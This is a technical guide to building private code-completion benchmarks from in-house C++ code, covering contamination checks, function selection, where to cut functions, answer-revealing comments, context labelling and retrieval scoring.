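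The organisers did not report error rates at a fixed threshold because researchers don't agree on an acceptable rate of false alarms. They warn that avoiding false alarms means keeping only a small fraction of the files a method flags. Short texts are even harder to test. The other team's results got worse when it cut files to their first 200 or 300 tokens, so it makes sense to test the whole file rather than one function.

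*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids a fixed threshold by comparing code with altered copies of itself. A language model makes ten variants by renaming functions and variables, and the method flags the original if it has a lower perplexity than every variant. If the model being tested returns only text, the method gives it the first part of each version and measures how much of the model's continuation matches the real one. It flags the original if the original has the closest match.

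To test the method, Li and colleagues continued training two models on half of a set of programming problems, mixed with web text, and then used the method to try to tell the two halves apart. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Passes over the problems | Accuracy with probabilities (Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B) | Accuracy with text only (Qwen2.5-7B / Llama-3.1-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% / 70% | 55% / 52% |
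| 3 | 89% / 82% | 66% / 63% |
| 5 | 91% / 84% | 82% / 79% |

After one pass, the method misclassified 25% to 30% of the items when it used probabilities and was barely better than guessing without them. Even these figures are probably too favourable. Before the experiment, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original version had the lowest perplexity, because the models might have seen it. This would also have removed problems whose original names were just more natural than the replacements, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. On the public benchmark HumanEval, the method flagged 70.7% of the problems for Qwen2.5-7B when it used probabilities and 16.5% when it used text. These two figures are too far apart for either to be a dependable estimate of how much leaked.

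False alarms do the most harm when leaks are rare. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that combines perplexity with other signals, such as similarity to the reference solution. They tested it on 108 problems that earlier researchers had found in StarCoder-7B's training data, mixed with 108 others. It caught 65% to 69% of the leaked problems, and 59% to 64% of the problems it flagged were known leaks. These figures imply that it also flagged roughly 40% of the others, some of which may be undiscovered leaks. If five out of 100 private functions had leaked, the detector would, at the same rates, flag three or four of the five, along with about 38 of the 95 clean ones.

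A team can measure the false-alarm rate on its own code by adding two sets of controls: functions written after the model's release, which cannot have been in its training data, and functions from famous open-source projects, which almost certainly were. If the test flags most of the famous functions but flags the benchmark functions no more often than the new ones, heavy exposure to the benchmark is unlikely. The new functions should be similar to the benchmark functions in length and subject.

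A negative result doesn't show that an individual file was absent from the training data, because the text-only test could hardly detect a file that appeared in training only once. Failure to reproduce the code is also weak evidence of absence. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on benchmark items, its answer to one short Python problem followed the reference closely but renamed a variable and added a check, and its answer to another item was still wrong. A positive result is convincing when the model reproduces an arbitrary detail that could not be inferred from the prompt, such as a misspelled comment. The tester must turn off web search first, since a product might look the file up, as Copilot did.

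Hosted models limit these tests further. Some providers return probabilities for the tokens a model generates, but the perplexity comparison needs them for text the tester supplies. Testers can therefore often run only the weaker text-based test, and running it shows the items to the provider.

### Models fine-tuned on the company's own code

If a company has fine-tuned a model on its own code, the private functions may be in the training data even if no outsider has seen them. The company can check this directly because it holds the whole fine-tuning set and can search it. The checks on the base model's original training data are still needed.

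The fine-tuning data must not include the test functions. Picking the test functions at random is unsafe, because closely related functions, or the code that calls the test functions, can end up in the training data. Even loosely related items can help a model on the test, as they did when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MBPP.

Splitting by date means training on the code as it stood on a chosen day and testing on functions developers wrote later. A company would use the model the same way, training it on existing code and then using it for new work on the same projects. But a commit date records when a file changed, and the code in it may be much older. If someone moved the quota function into a new file after the cutoff, it would look new, so the team has to search the older code for near-duplicates of every test function.

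Splitting by repository keeps entire repositories out of training. The model then can't learn a test function's neighbours, callers or tests, so the score is a better guide to how it would handle a new project, though it may understate performance on existing ones. Programmers also copy code between repositories, so this split needs the same near-duplicate search. A team can also combine the two methods, as Kier and colleagues did for Pharo. Whichever split it uses, the team also needs to check that the search index for retrieval-augmented completion doesn't contain the answers.

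A fine-tuned model may still beat an untuned one because fine-tuning has fitted it to the company's libraries and habits. That is useful to a company choosing a tool for its own programmers, but it isn't evidence that the model would write better code anywhere else.

### Leak routes, checks and remaining doubts

| Leak route | Check | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source code copied into the repository | Licence notices, first commits and a near-duplicate search | The author may have rewritten the code too heavily for the search to match |
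| Company code released later | Comparison with the company's public repositories and shipped packages | Old releases may have disappeared from the web but not from training sets |
| Repository that was once public | The hosting service's log of visibility changes | The log may not go back far enough, and outsiders may hold copies |
| Source leak | Security incident records and a web search for in-house names | Nobody may have noticed the leak |
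| Code sent to an assistant | Plans, settings and terms for the whole life of the code | Developers may have used personal accounts, and outsiders can't see what a provider trained on |
| Fine-tuning on internal code | A split by date or repository, plus a search of the fine-tuning set | Reworded copies may remain in the training half |
| Any route the other checks missed | Membership inference with controls | The tests miss many seen files and flag many unseen ones |

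## Choosing functions and turning them into test items

After a team identifies which of its code is uncontaminated, it has to decide which functions to test and how much of each to show the model. The second decision alone can change a model's score by more than ten points.

### How three developers built the WeChat benchmark

Yang and colleagues studied how well retrieval-augmented completion works on closed-source code. Three senior developers from their group at Tencent, which owns WeChat, built the test set of 100 functions by hand over three weeks. Each developer had more than five years of industry experience.

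The three annotators followed four rules, covering significance, quality, context and difficulty. They chose only functions that were integral to developers' daily work, and only code from production systems that had been rigorously tested and were in live use. They then marked the code and documentation each function needed and graded each function as easy or hard. Finally, all three checked the annotations for consistency.

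The functions come from seven domains:

- `client call`: calls to services on other machines
- `connection`, `colib` and `encoding`: code built on coroutines, which are functions that can pause while they wait for something
- `kv`: data storage
- `mq`: message queues, which hold messages until another program is ready for them
- `utils`: general helper functions

That averages about 14 functions per domain. Judging by their names, most of the domains cover server infrastructure, and none is dedicated to the app's user interface.

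The paper leaves out several things that another team would need to repeat the work. It doesn't report how the developers found their candidates, how many they rejected, or whether they looked at code they had written. It also doesn't give the length of the functions or where the developers cut them. The annotators added comments to the items, but the paper doesn't describe how detailed these were. The only measure of effort it gives is "three weeks".

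The quality rule is a sensible way to get working reference completions, particularly because the benchmark scores similarity to the reference and doesn't run any tests. But it biases the set towards mature code by excluding all code that isn't in production yet, which programmers spend much of their time on.

### A procedure for drawing functions

A team starting from nothing can keep the WeChat rules and add the missing steps:

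1. Define the pool: which repositories, which language, and the code as it stood on which day.
2. Exclude generated, third-party and trivial code with a script.
3. Group near-duplicates and keep one function from each group.
4. Assign every remaining function to a domain, and put each domain's functions in random order.
5. Have experts go down each list, accepting or rejecting every function with a written reason, until the domain has enough.
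6. Cut each accepted function and write its record.

The criterion "integral to daily work" is hard to apply consistently, so it helps to enforce part of it when building the pool, for example by admitting only functions edited in the past year. This also removes dead code, which experts would otherwise have to recognise.

Generated code is the easiest and most important kind of code to exclude. WeChat's systems exchange data in a format called Protocol Buffers, whose compiler generates C++ files full of repeated templates. Yang and colleagues removed these files from their retrieval corpus. The files don't belong in the test items either, because programmers don't write them by hand.

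A plain random draw would produce many trivial functions that only return a stored value or pass their arguments on to another function. The Django tasks in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* use 3,539 methods from a mature, widely used project, and the median method is only four lines long. *CoreCodeBench* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 12 Python repositories, filtered out simple condition checks and helper functions and required each removed block to have more than ten lines. That threshold would exclude the quota function, whose body is exactly ten lines including the closing brace. For C++, a minimum of about five statements is probably enough, and the experts can reject longer functions that are still trivial.

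Other filters depend on what the removed code contains. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes JetComplete, an internal benchmark at the software company JetBrains. The team dropped items whose missing part was mostly comments, literal values or white space, then had a language model look for placeholders and broken code. JetComplete was built from open-source code, so they could use any model for this step, but a team with private code needs one that runs on its own machines.

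If the team plans to score completions by running tests, it also needs to know that the tests would fail on a wrong answer. For the Django tasks, the researchers replaced each method's body with `return None`, ran the whole test suite and excluded any method whose replacement caused no test to fail. This check is easy to automate, but it favours code that is already well tested.

Exclusions can also remove relevant code. Mostly the same researchers built an automatic test set from WeChat's backend code and filtered out files with extensive Chinese comments, but the prompts for the hand-annotated benchmark were in Chinese. A team should therefore count what each filter removes and read a few dozen of the discarded functions.

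Near-duplicates inside the pool distort the score even if none of the code has ever been public. If forty services each have a lightly edited copy of the same retry loop, a random draw could easily pick up several, and a model that handles the loop well would get credit for each one. The placeholder comparison used to search public code can also find these copies. Cao, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 672 code benchmarks in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* and found that 67.1% either did not remove duplicates or did not mention doing so.

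### The bias in expert choice

Experts who choose functions freely will choose ones they remember, which are likely to be functions they wrote, functions that once caused trouble, or functions they consider well made. Even if the experts choose in good faith, a hundred memorable functions aren't a representative sample of a codebase.

Experts who know what the benchmark is for can bias it in a subtler way. If it will test retrieval-augmented completion, they may prefer functions with obvious dependencies, because the context for these is easier to mark. The benchmark would then make retrieval look more useful than it is. The WeChat developers belonged to the same group as the researchers, so this could have happened there, but readers can't check this from the paper.

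Presenting functions in random order within each domain limits both biases, because the experts see a random selection. They can still reject a function, so the written reason matters. Good reasons are that the function is trivial, obsolete, generated, a copy the script missed, or impossible to understand without knowledge that isn't written down. Being badly written or too hard is not a good reason, since programmers have to complete such code too. A second expert can review a sample of the rejections, and the team can compare the lengths of accepted and rejected functions. If the experts rejected most of the long ones, the benchmark will be easier than the codebase.

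Sampling by domain makes sure that small but important areas appear at all. It also means that a plain average no longer represents the codebase, because every domain counts equally whatever its size. To correct for this, weight each domain's score by its share of the eligible functions:

*S* = Σ *w_d* · *s_d*

Here *s_d* is the average score in domain *d*, and *w_d* is the domain's share of eligible functions. If 10% of a codebase's eligible functions are in storage and 90% are in utilities, a model that scores 40 on storage and 70 on utilities has a plain average of 55 but a weighted score of 67. The rejection records can also be used to estimate how many functions are eligible in each domain. If the pool has 4,000 utility functions and the experts accept 30 of the first 100, about 1,200 are eligible, and that is the number to use in the weights.

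Teams can still include functions they know to be troublesome, as long as they mark these items as hand-picked and report their scores separately.

### Where to cut a function

If a function is cut after its signature, the model has only the function's name, its parameters and the code above it, and has to work out what the function is for. *From Context to Intent* (Li, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that had to complete a function called `serialize_data`. The surrounding code had a `v1` version tag, which implied that an older system needed the data as XML, but the model wrote JSON.

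Giving the model a comment as well removes most of that guesswork. With the developers' description of the function, the model in the example wrote XML. Li and colleagues measured the difference on DevEval, a public benchmark that scores completions by running tests:

| Model | Correct without a description | Correct with a description |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 17.5% | 32.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder (16B) | 21.3% | 34.3% |
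| GPT-4o | 29.6% | 42.6% |

All three models are old, so the gap may differ for current ones. But an item without a comment still tests whether the model can infer what the programmer wants, while an item with one mainly tests whether it can implement a stated requirement in this codebase.

Cutting a function in the middle of its body shows the model how the programmer started, but on the Django methods, writing the second half was usually harder than writing the whole body. Claude Opus 4.5 got 88.0% right when it wrote the whole body and 76.6% when it wrote the second half. GPT-5 fell from 84.7% to 78.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 83.0% to 51.3%. The cut was not the only difference, because the models also had less context. For the whole body, they had a description of the method and the rest of the file, whereas for the second half they saw only the code above the gap, with no added description.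 The second half also required them to continue from an exact point, which can be hard for a model trained to answer in complete blocks.

Still, the choice of task changed which model scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 6.4 points higher than GPT-4.1 on completing whole function bodies, but 13.7 points lower on completing their second halves. A company that compared them on the wrong kind of item would have chosen the worse model for its purpose.

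In the quota function, a cut after the fifth line of the body would leave this visible:

```cpp
    const std::string key = MakeQuotaKey(uid);
    std::string value;
    for (int i = 0; i < kMaxKvRetries; ++i) {
        int ret = kv.Get(key, &value);
        if (ret == kKvOk) return ParseQuota(value, quota);
```

The prompt now shows how `Get` returns its results, which was the main information the model needed from another file. The completion must still handle a missing record, the delay between attempts and the final error, so the item now tests error handling.

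A mid-body cut does make scoring against the reference fairer, because the programmer has already chosen the variable names and overall structure, which leaves fewer correct ways to finish.

The cut should fall where programmers ask for completions. If the editor's logs show that most requests for multi-line completions come right after a signature, the cut should go there. Random positions are a poor substitute because, as Pavlichenko and colleagues point out, users write meaningful units, such as a function or the body of a loop, rather than random chunks of a file. Their tool therefore uses the code's syntax to place cuts, including some in the middle of a line or word, where a programmer might pause. *MHRC-Bench* (2026), a completion benchmark for hardware design code, removes only complete syntactic units and takes just one item from each file to keep the items independent. Likewise,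 three cuts in one function provide less evidence than one cut in each of three functions.

### Comments that give the answer away

Much real code has no comments to show the model being tested. In the Django test set, 78% of the methods had no documentation, so the researchers had a language model write it. The WeChat annotators wrote comments themselves. In both cases the comments were based on finished code, whereas a programmer using a completion tool writes the comment before the code exists. Someone who has just read a function tends to describe how it works.

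*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) has a four-level scale for how much of a solution a description reveals. The invented comments below illustrate each level for the quota function.

| Level | What the comment discloses | Example for the quota function |
|---|---|---|
| 0, interface | The function's name, location and how to call it | "Takes a store client, a user ID and a pointer for the result." |
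| 1, contract | What it does, as seen from outside | "Gives the user's quota, or the default if the user has no record. Returns 0 on success." |
| 2, mechanism | How it works, or which helpers it calls | "Calls `KvClient::Get` in a loop and sleeps between attempts." |
| 3, transcription | Nearly every step of the code | "If `Get` returns `kKvOk`, parse the value and return. If it returns `kKvNotFound`, store the default and return 0. Otherwise sleep and try again." |

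At level 3 the model only has to translate English into C++. Level 2 is more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary helpful comment. It also invalidates the context label. A comment that names `KvClient::Get` supplies part of what the retrieval system was supposed to find, so the item can no longer be used to test whether the system would have found it.

The level of detail in a description affects scores. In *ComplexCodeEval* (2024), models generally produced code closer to the reference when given machine-written descriptions, which were more detailed than the developers' originals. *YABLoCo* (2025), a benchmark of 215 functions, used GPT-4o to write short descriptions and suggested using them as a "hard" version of the test. Because GPT-4o was given the function bodies, even these short descriptions needed checking.

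Automatic quality filters can increase the share of descriptions that give away the answer. To weed out useless descriptions in *CoreCodeBench*, Fu and colleagues ran four models with and without each description. They kept an item if the description helped or if no model could solve it, which left 48.56% of the items. This filter removes empty and misleading text, but a description that spells out the answer passes easily because it helps more than any other. Fu and colleagues had also told the model that wrote the descriptions to explain every conditional branch.

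The safest course is to leave the developers' own comments unchanged, whatever they disclose, because a completion tool would also see a programmer's comments in real use. If a function has no comments, the team can cut after the signature and accept a harder item. If the team does add a comment, the annotator should not go beyond level 1. The instructions in *Code2Bench* (2025) are a good model because they ask for "implementation-agnostic" descriptions from which someone could rewrite the function in any programming language. A second person should then rate the comment on the scale. If there is any doubt, the team can run the item both with and without the comment.

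### The automatic alternative

The WeChat paper's six authors all worked on another test set, which needed no annotators and is described in *RAG or Fine-tuning?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025). The team started from a snapshot of the same department's backend C++ code and removed duplicate files, generated code, files with unusually long macro definitions and files full of Chinese comments. This left 163,746 files, of which they reserved 20,000 for testing.

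The researchers then used a sliding window to cut the files into items, with 20 consecutive lines as the prompt and the next line as the answer. They skipped answers that were only a comment or a single symbol, and drew 50,000 of the remaining items at random. Prompts averaged 247 tokens and answers averaged 17.

This method could produce nine items from the quota function: the signature and eight lines of the body. The two comment lines and the two lines with only a closing brace don't qualify. The items would vary a great deal in what they tested. Predicting `int ret = kv.Get(key, &value);` requires some knowledge of the in-house storage library. Predicting the next line is much easier, because the status code is already in view. Predicting the signature exactly is partly luck, because the programmer could have called the user's number something other than `uid`.

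The automatic set is better at detecting small differences. The best model Wang and colleagues tested got about 28% of the lines exactly right before they adapted it to the code. If the items were independent, the margin of error on that figure would be about 0.4 percentage points with 50,000 items and about nine points with 100. The true margin is somewhat larger because lines from the same file resemble one another. The large set also covers ordinary code that no expert would think to choose, and a team can rebuild it from new code at any time.

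Its weakness is a lack of realism. An editor can usually send far more than 20 lines to the model, so the scores may understate what a real tool would achieve. Most items also require so little that a model can do well by continuing the local pattern. This kind of test suits a company that wants to compare two settings of a line-completion tool.

The annotated set is better for testing whether a model can plan a whole function around in-house code, and for finding what was missing when it fails. A hundred items are enough to show large differences, such as whether retrieval helps at all, but too few to rank models that score within a few points of each other.

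The two sets also work well together. A team can narrow down its models and settings with the automatic set, then test the remaining ones on the annotated functions. Both sets have to stay out of any fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues separated their test files from the 120,000 files they used for fine-tuning and retrieval, but the duplicate removal they describe covers only whole files, so copies of the same function could still appear in both groups.

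### What an item costs

Three people working full time for three weeks would spend 45 working days, or 360 hours at eight hours a day, which is 3.6 hours for each of the 100 functions. This is an upper limit for a normal working week, since the paper doesn't report that the developers worked on this full time. If they spent half their time on it, each function took 1.8 hours.

The closest comparison is *CoreCodeBench*, whose three full-time annotators reviewed about one task an hour. They had less to do because software had already chosen the code, removed part of it and written the description. They only judged whether the description was readable, accurate and complete, and 78.55% of the items in the sample they inspected passed.

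The comparison gives some idea of how thorough the WeChat checks could have been. If all three developers had each spent an hour checking each item, the checks would have taken 300 hours, leaving 36 minutes per item for finding the function, marking its context, writing comments and grading it. That seems too little time, so they probably checked faster than the *CoreCodeBench* annotators, which is plausible for people who already knew the code.

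A new team could plan on two to four hours per accepted item, plus five or ten minutes for every function it rejects. Assuming a senior developer costs $100 an hour, 100 items would cost $20,000 to $40,000. Building 50,000 items at the WeChat team's maximum rate would take 180,000 hours, or about 90 years of one person's work, so hand-annotated test sets will always be small.

The time spent on each item is worth recording. When Cao and colleagues asked 49 researchers about their checklist for benchmark builders, one suggestion was to record how much time and money the work takes. These records also show which domains are slow to annotate, which helps when the team has to replace items later.

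### A complete record

The finished record for the quota function might look like this. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | `kv-009`, version 1 |
| Source | `storage/quota/user_quota.cpp`, lines 41–53, at commit `4f1c2a9` |
| Domain and draw | Storage (`kv`); twelfth in the random order, ninth accepted |
| Decision | Accept: in production, three edits in the past year, and a mistake would lock users out |
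| Near-duplicates | Two similar functions in the pool, both now excluded |
| Training-data check | An employee wrote it in-house; no public match on review; the repository has never been public |
| Cut | After the signature, at the end of line 43 |
| Prompt | Lines 1–43, including the developers' two comment lines |
| Reference completion | Lines 44–53, unchanged |
| Comment | The developers' own; level 2, because "retries if a read fails" reveals the loop |
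| Context label | The `Get` declaration, return codes and retry constants in `kv_client.h`; the key and parsing functions, default quota and error code in `quota_util.h` |
| Difficulty grade | Easy: the retry loop is a common pattern |
| People and time | One annotator and two checkers; 1 hour 50 minutes in total |

For rejected functions, the team needs to record only the source, the draw and the decision. If the team later wants to test mid-body completion, it can make a second version of the item by moving the cut to the end of line 48. It should score the two versions separately. It should also recheck the context label for the second version, because some of what the label lists will already be in the prompt.

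## Labelling the context each function needs

*DevEval* (Li, Li et al., 2024) analysed more than a million functions from 500 Python projects and found that 73% depended on other code in the same project. About 30% of those dependencies were in a different file. The context label records each function's dependencies so that the team can tell why a completion failed.

### Why the function's own file is not enough

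A model usually guesses when its prompt lacks a definition it needs. In an example from *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a model had to complete a test for a method that rewrites names in a different style. The model called `convert_camel_to_snake`, a name suggested by the surrounding code, but the method was named `camel_to_snake` and belonged to a class in another file. The model used the correct name when the prompt included that class.

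Even with no repository code in the prompt, the models that Li and colleagues tested used 15% to 19% of the dependencies in the developers' own code, partly because function names follow predictable conventions, so models can guess some of them. Remembering code from public repositories may also have helped.

The rest of the file helps a great deal. GPT-4, now long superseded, wrote 17.4% of the *DevEval* functions correctly from a description and signature alone. This rose to 47.4% with the code above the function and 53.0% with the code below it as well. What the file lacks can be of several kinds:

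| Kind of context | What it provides | Example in storage code |
|---|---|---|
| Type and class definitions | The fields and methods that exist | The `KvClient` class |
| Called functions | Arguments, results and behaviour on failure | `ParseQuota`, which fills in a number and returns a status code |
| Constants and macros | Fixed values, and shorthand that the compiler expands into other code | `kMaxKvRetries` |
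| Message formats | The fields in stored or transmitted data | The Protocol Buffers file that defines a quota record |
| Similar functions | House style and common patterns | Another function that reads user data with retries |
| Calling code | What the rest of the program expects | A login service that treats any nonzero result as a failure |
| Documentation | Rules that aren't obvious from the code | A note that new users have no quota record |

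The code that calls a function is easy to overlook because no name in the function's body leads to it. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (2026) argues that benchmarks should link each function to its callers.

In C++, a definition can be several steps away from the file that uses it, because headers include other headers. When Yang and colleagues built their retrieval corpus at WeChat, they followed these chains to the end and converted macros into entries that look like functions. They also took message formats from the original Protocol Buffers files, which are much shorter than the C++ generated from them. Annotators should mark the original files for the same reason.

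### What counts as needed

Without a written rule, two annotators can mark very different amounts of code as context for the same function. The rule can be minimal, covering only what is strictly necessary to write a correct body, or broader, covering whatever an experienced developer would open while writing it. The WeChat annotators relied on professional experience, which is closer to the broader rule.

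The broader rule is more realistic but harder to apply consistently, because what people open depends on what they remember. A senior developer who has used `KvClient` for five years wouldn't open `kv_client.h`, but a model that has never seen the library needs it. The minimal rule avoids this problem and is easier to check, because someone can try to write the function from the marked code alone. But it excludes similar functions, which are almost never strictly necessary. This is a serious omission, because similar functions improved completions at WeChat more than definitions did.

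A team can get most of the benefit of both rules by keeping two lists. The "needed" list contains the code that a competent C++ programmer new to the codebase would need in order to write a correct body. The "helpful" list contains similar functions and anything else worth opening. The team then scores retrieval against the needed list, without penalizing the search for returning items on the helpful list.

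*ContextBench* (2026) applied a minimal rule to 1,136 tasks for coding agents, drawn from SWE-bench Verified and three other public benchmarks. Its annotators, who couldn't see one another's labels, traced the functions, classes and data that the developers' fix relied on. The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it attempt the fix five times. If at least one attempt passed the project's tests, the label counted as sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything redundant. If all five failed, two more annotators each labelled the task and repeated the test, and the three agreed on a final version.

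Labelling a *ContextBench* task took an expert about 40 minutes on average, with a range of 20 to 90 minutes. At that rate, labelling 100 tasks would take about 67 hours, not including checks by other people. Single functions should be quicker to label, because *ContextBench* labels average about 460 lines across four files, even under a rule that keeps them minimal.

Testing the labels with GPT-5 is a good idea, but the test is less reliable on public code because GPT-5 may have passed some tests from memory even though the labelled context was incomplete. OpenAI's audit found that a slightly later model, GPT-5.2, could recall fixes from SWE-bench Verified. Private code largely removes this problem if the model runs on the company's own machines.

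### Using software for the first pass

Software can find many of the dependencies before an annotator starts. To build *CrossCodeEval*, Ding and colleagues replaced classes imported from elsewhere in the project with empty ones, then ran a compiler or code checker. The new errors showed where the original code relied on another file. A C++ team can do something similar by removing one `#include` line at a time and noting which names the compiler no longer recognises, though this can miss names that another header also supplies.

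Ding and colleagues then checked whether people agreed that the items needed outside code. Six of the authors reviewed 100 Python and 50 Java items, with two reviewers per item.

| Question | Main answer (Python / Java) | Agreement (Python / Java) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer contain a name that requires looking at another file? | Yes: 99% / 100% | 98% / 100% |
| Can you predict the answer from the current file alone? | No: 88.5% / 88% | 89% / 84% |
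| Would you remove this item from the dataset? | No: 91.5% / 80% | 88% / 76% |

The reviewers agreed easily on whether a name came from another file, but less easily on whether an item was good. Many of the items they wanted to remove had long text strings in the answer, which nobody could predict from any context. The reviewers had also built the dataset, so outsiders might have judged it more harshly. The second question is still worth borrowing. If an annotator can write the function from the prompt alone, its needed list should be empty.

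*CoderEval* and *DevEval* show what automatic labels can record and where people are still needed. In *CoderEval*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2023) used program analysis to find every external type, variable and function that the developers' code used. They then assigned each function to one of six levels by its most distant dependency: none beyond the language itself, the standard library, a public library, the same class, the same file or another file in the project. For *DevEval*, 13 developers read the code and listed its dependencies by hand.

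| | *CoderEval* | *DevEval* |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Program analysis | Developers reading the code |
| Dependencies covered | Libraries and project code | Project code only |
| Location | Six levels, up to another file in the project | Same class, same file or another file |
| Identification | Name | Full path, such as `A.py::ClassB::close` |

The full path matters because a large project may have dozens of functions called `close`. *DevEval*'s scheme is the better starting point for a private benchmark, though *CoderEval*'s levels are more useful for reporting results. Without any of the project's code, ChatGPT got 35.9% of the Python functions right on a single attempt if they needed nothing beyond the language and its standard library, but only 9.6% if they needed another file in the project.

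Both schemes record only what the developers' code uses, so they omit similar functions, callers and documentation. *CoderEval* also favours simpler functions, because it includes only those with fewer than ten outside names. The quota function's body uses ten in-house names, so it would have been excluded.

### A labelling procedure

The first pass gives the annotator a list of names. The remaining steps are:

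1. Read only the prompt, and write down what to look up before attempting the body.
2. Uncover the reference completion, and add every name that the prompt and the standard library don't define.
3. Find each definition in the version of the code that the item came from. Mark the smallest complete piece, such as one declaration and its comment, and record the file, the line numbers and a short reason.
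4. Put each piece on the needed list or the helpful list, or leave it out.
5. Search for other places that provide the same information, and record them as alternatives.
6. Give the prompt and the needed pieces to a colleague who hasn't seen the answer, and ask what is missing.

For the quota function, the needed list has three pieces.

| Piece | Location | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of `KvClient::Get` | `kv_client.h`, lines 58–63 | It returns a status code and puts the value in its second argument |
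| Return codes and retry constants | `kv_client.h`, lines 12–21 | They separate a missing record from a failed read, and set the number of attempts and the delay |
| Quota helpers | `quota_util.h`, lines 9–24 | They build the key, parse the value and define the default quota and the error code |

The three pieces cover nine of the ten in-house names. The tenth, `SleepMs`, isn't strictly necessary because the standard library can also pause a program. That judgement would be wrong in code built on coroutines, where an ordinary pause can block every other task on the same thread. A reviewer needs the written reason for the label to catch such a mistake.

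### Scoring a search against the labels

The labels allow a team to score the search separately from the model. If *L* is the set of needed pieces and *F* is the set of pieces the search found, then:

Precision = |*L* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|

Recall = |*L* ∩ *F*| / |*L*|

Precision is the share of the search results that the function needs. Recall is the share of the needed pieces that the search found.

Suppose a search returns four snippets for the quota function, the number Yang and colleagues used at WeChat:

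| Snippet | On the needed list? |
|---|---|
| Declaration of `KvClient::Get` | Yes |
| Quota helpers | Yes |
| Declaration of `KvClient::Set` | No |
| `GetUserProfile`, which reads a profile with a similar retry loop | No |

Two of the four snippets are on the list, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The search found two of the three needed pieces, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. If `GetUserProfile` is on the helpful list, the team leaves it out of the calculation, and precision rises to 2/3.

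Scores depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Recall for the same search is 1.00 when counted by file, because the search found something in both `kv_client.h` and `quota_util.h`, even though it missed the return codes. *ContextBench* measured agents by file, by block (a whole function or class) and by line. GPT-5's precision was 0.71 by file but 0.30 by line, because the agent often opened the right file and read far more of it than it needed. Whole declarations are a sensible unit for function-level completion, since half a declaration is rarely useful. Recall is undefined for functions with an empty needed list, so the team has to leave them out of the recall average and report how many there are.

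Recall gives every piece equal weight, but the pieces are rarely equally important. In one *ContextBench* case, an agent fixing the Python library Requests found two methods of a dictionary class but not the code that creates a new dictionary. Without that code, it passed the wrong kind of data to the class, and 26 tests failed, even though its search had found much of the class.

*DevEval* and *EvoCodeBench* (2024) define "recall" as the share of labelled dependencies that appear in the code the model writes, not in the search results. For the quota function, the search might find `ParseQuota` but the model might still write its own parsing code. Search recall would count `ParseQuota` as a success, while *DevEval*'s recall would count it as a miss. Reporting both shows whether the search missed a dependency or the model didn't use it, although a model can sometimes write correct code without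 the developers' chosen helper.

### Separating failure to find from failure to use

To find out why completions fail, the team runs each item under three conditions: with no added context, with the labelled context and with whatever the search retrieves. RepoBench, an older completion benchmark, similarly tested search and completion separately and then together.

| No added context | Labelled context | Retrieved context | Likely explanation |
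|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The search works |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The search missed something or added distracting code |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The model can't use the context, or the label is incomplete |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The label is probably missing something useful |
| Right | Right | Right | The model didn't need the context |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The search results misled the model |

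Average scores show how much a better search could help. If a model averages 40 with no added context, 55 with retrieved context and 70 with the labelled context, the search has achieved half of the possible 30-point gain. A better search could add about 15 more points, but further gains would need a better model or prompt.

Having the right code in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. Li and colleagues describe a case where GPT-3.5 called a nonexistent function, `create_connection`, although the correct one, `connect`, was in its prompt. *ContextBench* found a similar problem in newer agents. Each agent had to list the code it considered essential before submitting a fix. Depending on the model, the agents left out between 18% and 44% of the labelled code they had already looked at.

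Ding and colleagues had no hand-made context labels, so they used a rougher version of the three conditions, replacing labelled context with results from a search whose query included the correct answer. StarCoder, a 2023 model, completed 8.8% of the Python statements exactly with only the current file, 15.7% with ordinary search results and 21.0% with results from the query that included the answer. But of the 419 statements that StarCoder got right with the ordinary search, it got 327 wrong when the query included the answer, while 468 others changed from wrong to right. One item's pattern is therefore weak evidence of a cause, and the team should look for patterns across many items.

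Labels chosen by someone who has seen the answer give a more direct estimate of what the best possible search would find. *SpecAgent* (2025) automates this labelling with an "oracle" agent, which reads the real implementation and then selects context from other files. The model being tested never sees the implementation. The researchers also removed any code that copied or paraphrased the target function. Hand-made labels need the same filter, because if the helpful list included a near-copy of the quota function, the model could copy it instead of writing the function itself.

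The prompts should also be about the same length. If the labelled context is 30 lines long and the search returns 200, part of the difference in scores may come from the extra length. The team can check this by padding the labelled context with unrelated code from the same repository.

Yang and colleagues published scores with and without retrieved code, but no separate score for the context their annotators had marked. These scores show that retrieval helped, but not how close it came to the best possible result.

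### Errors in the labels

Annotators who have seen the answer tend to label the context for the original developer's solution and overlook other good solutions. If `kv_client.h` also contains `GetWithRetry`, a model could call that function instead of using the retry constants, but an annotator working backwards from the reference completion would probably never look for it. Annotators can reduce this bias by seeing the answer only after they have listed what they would look up, because any items the answer doesn't use point to other possible solutions.

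*ContextBench* tested how much its labels depended on the choice of fix. For 82 tasks with more than one fix that passed the tests, the researchers labelled the context for each fix separately. The labels for the same task varied little, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.95. However, fixes for the same bug usually change the same code, while developers writing a whole function from scratch have more freedom. People building a private benchmark should therefore repeat this test on a few of their own functions.

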